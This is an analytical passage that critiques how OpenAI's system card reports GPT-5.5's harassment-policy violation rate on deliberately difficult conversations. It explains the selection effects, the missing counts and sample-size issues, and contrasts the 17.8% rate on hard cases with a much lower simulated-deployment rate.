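| Item | What OpenAI published | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model avoids disallowed output on deliberately difficult conversations | The rate concerns difficult cases |
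| Target distribution | "Challenging examples from production data" | Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which conversations would qualify |
| Entry of prompts | OpenAI built the set around cases its models handled badly | The rate is probably far above the rate in ordinary use |
| Filtering models | Existing OpenAI models, unnamed | The set may miss faults that are new in GPT-5.5, and a comparison with another company's model would be unfair |
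| Unit | The share of outputs that are not unsafe | The number of replies per conversation is unclear |
| Exact counts | None | No reader can calculate an interval |
| Reruns | None for this model | The older models' harassment scores are the same in the March and April cards, so this category looks stable, unless OpenAI reused the results |
| Clustering | None | The effective sample size is unknown |
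| Weights | None | A rare kind of conversation may count as much as a common one |
| Fixed in advance | The set dates from 2025, though OpenAI may have changed it | OpenAI probably did not choose most of the prompts by looking at GPT-5.5's failures |

The widest claim this design supports is that GPT-5.5, without OpenAI's other safeguards, broke the harassment policy on about 18% of a set of conversations that earlier OpenAI models had handled badly. It is also reasonable to conclude that such conversations remain a problem for the model. The design doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4, which failed on 21.0%. If the two models' results were independent, the set would need about 1,200 harassment prompts before a gap of that size was unlikely to be chance, though fewer could be enough if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. OpenAI describes the two models as on par.

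In the same card, OpenAI estimates from a simulated deployment that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or 560 in a million, would be marked as potentially breaking the harassment policy. The rate on the selected conversations, 17.8%, is about 320 times as high. Many readers will mistake that higher rate for the rate across all replies, which would mean 178,000 violations in a million.

OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower than its forecast for GPT-5.5, because the forecast ignores the company's other safeguards, but it warns that the method can have significant biases. GPT-5.4's harassment rate in production was about 1.7 times its forecast. If the forecast for GPT-5.5 is too low by the same factor, the real rate is about 0.1%, and the rate on the selected conversations is still about 180 times as high.
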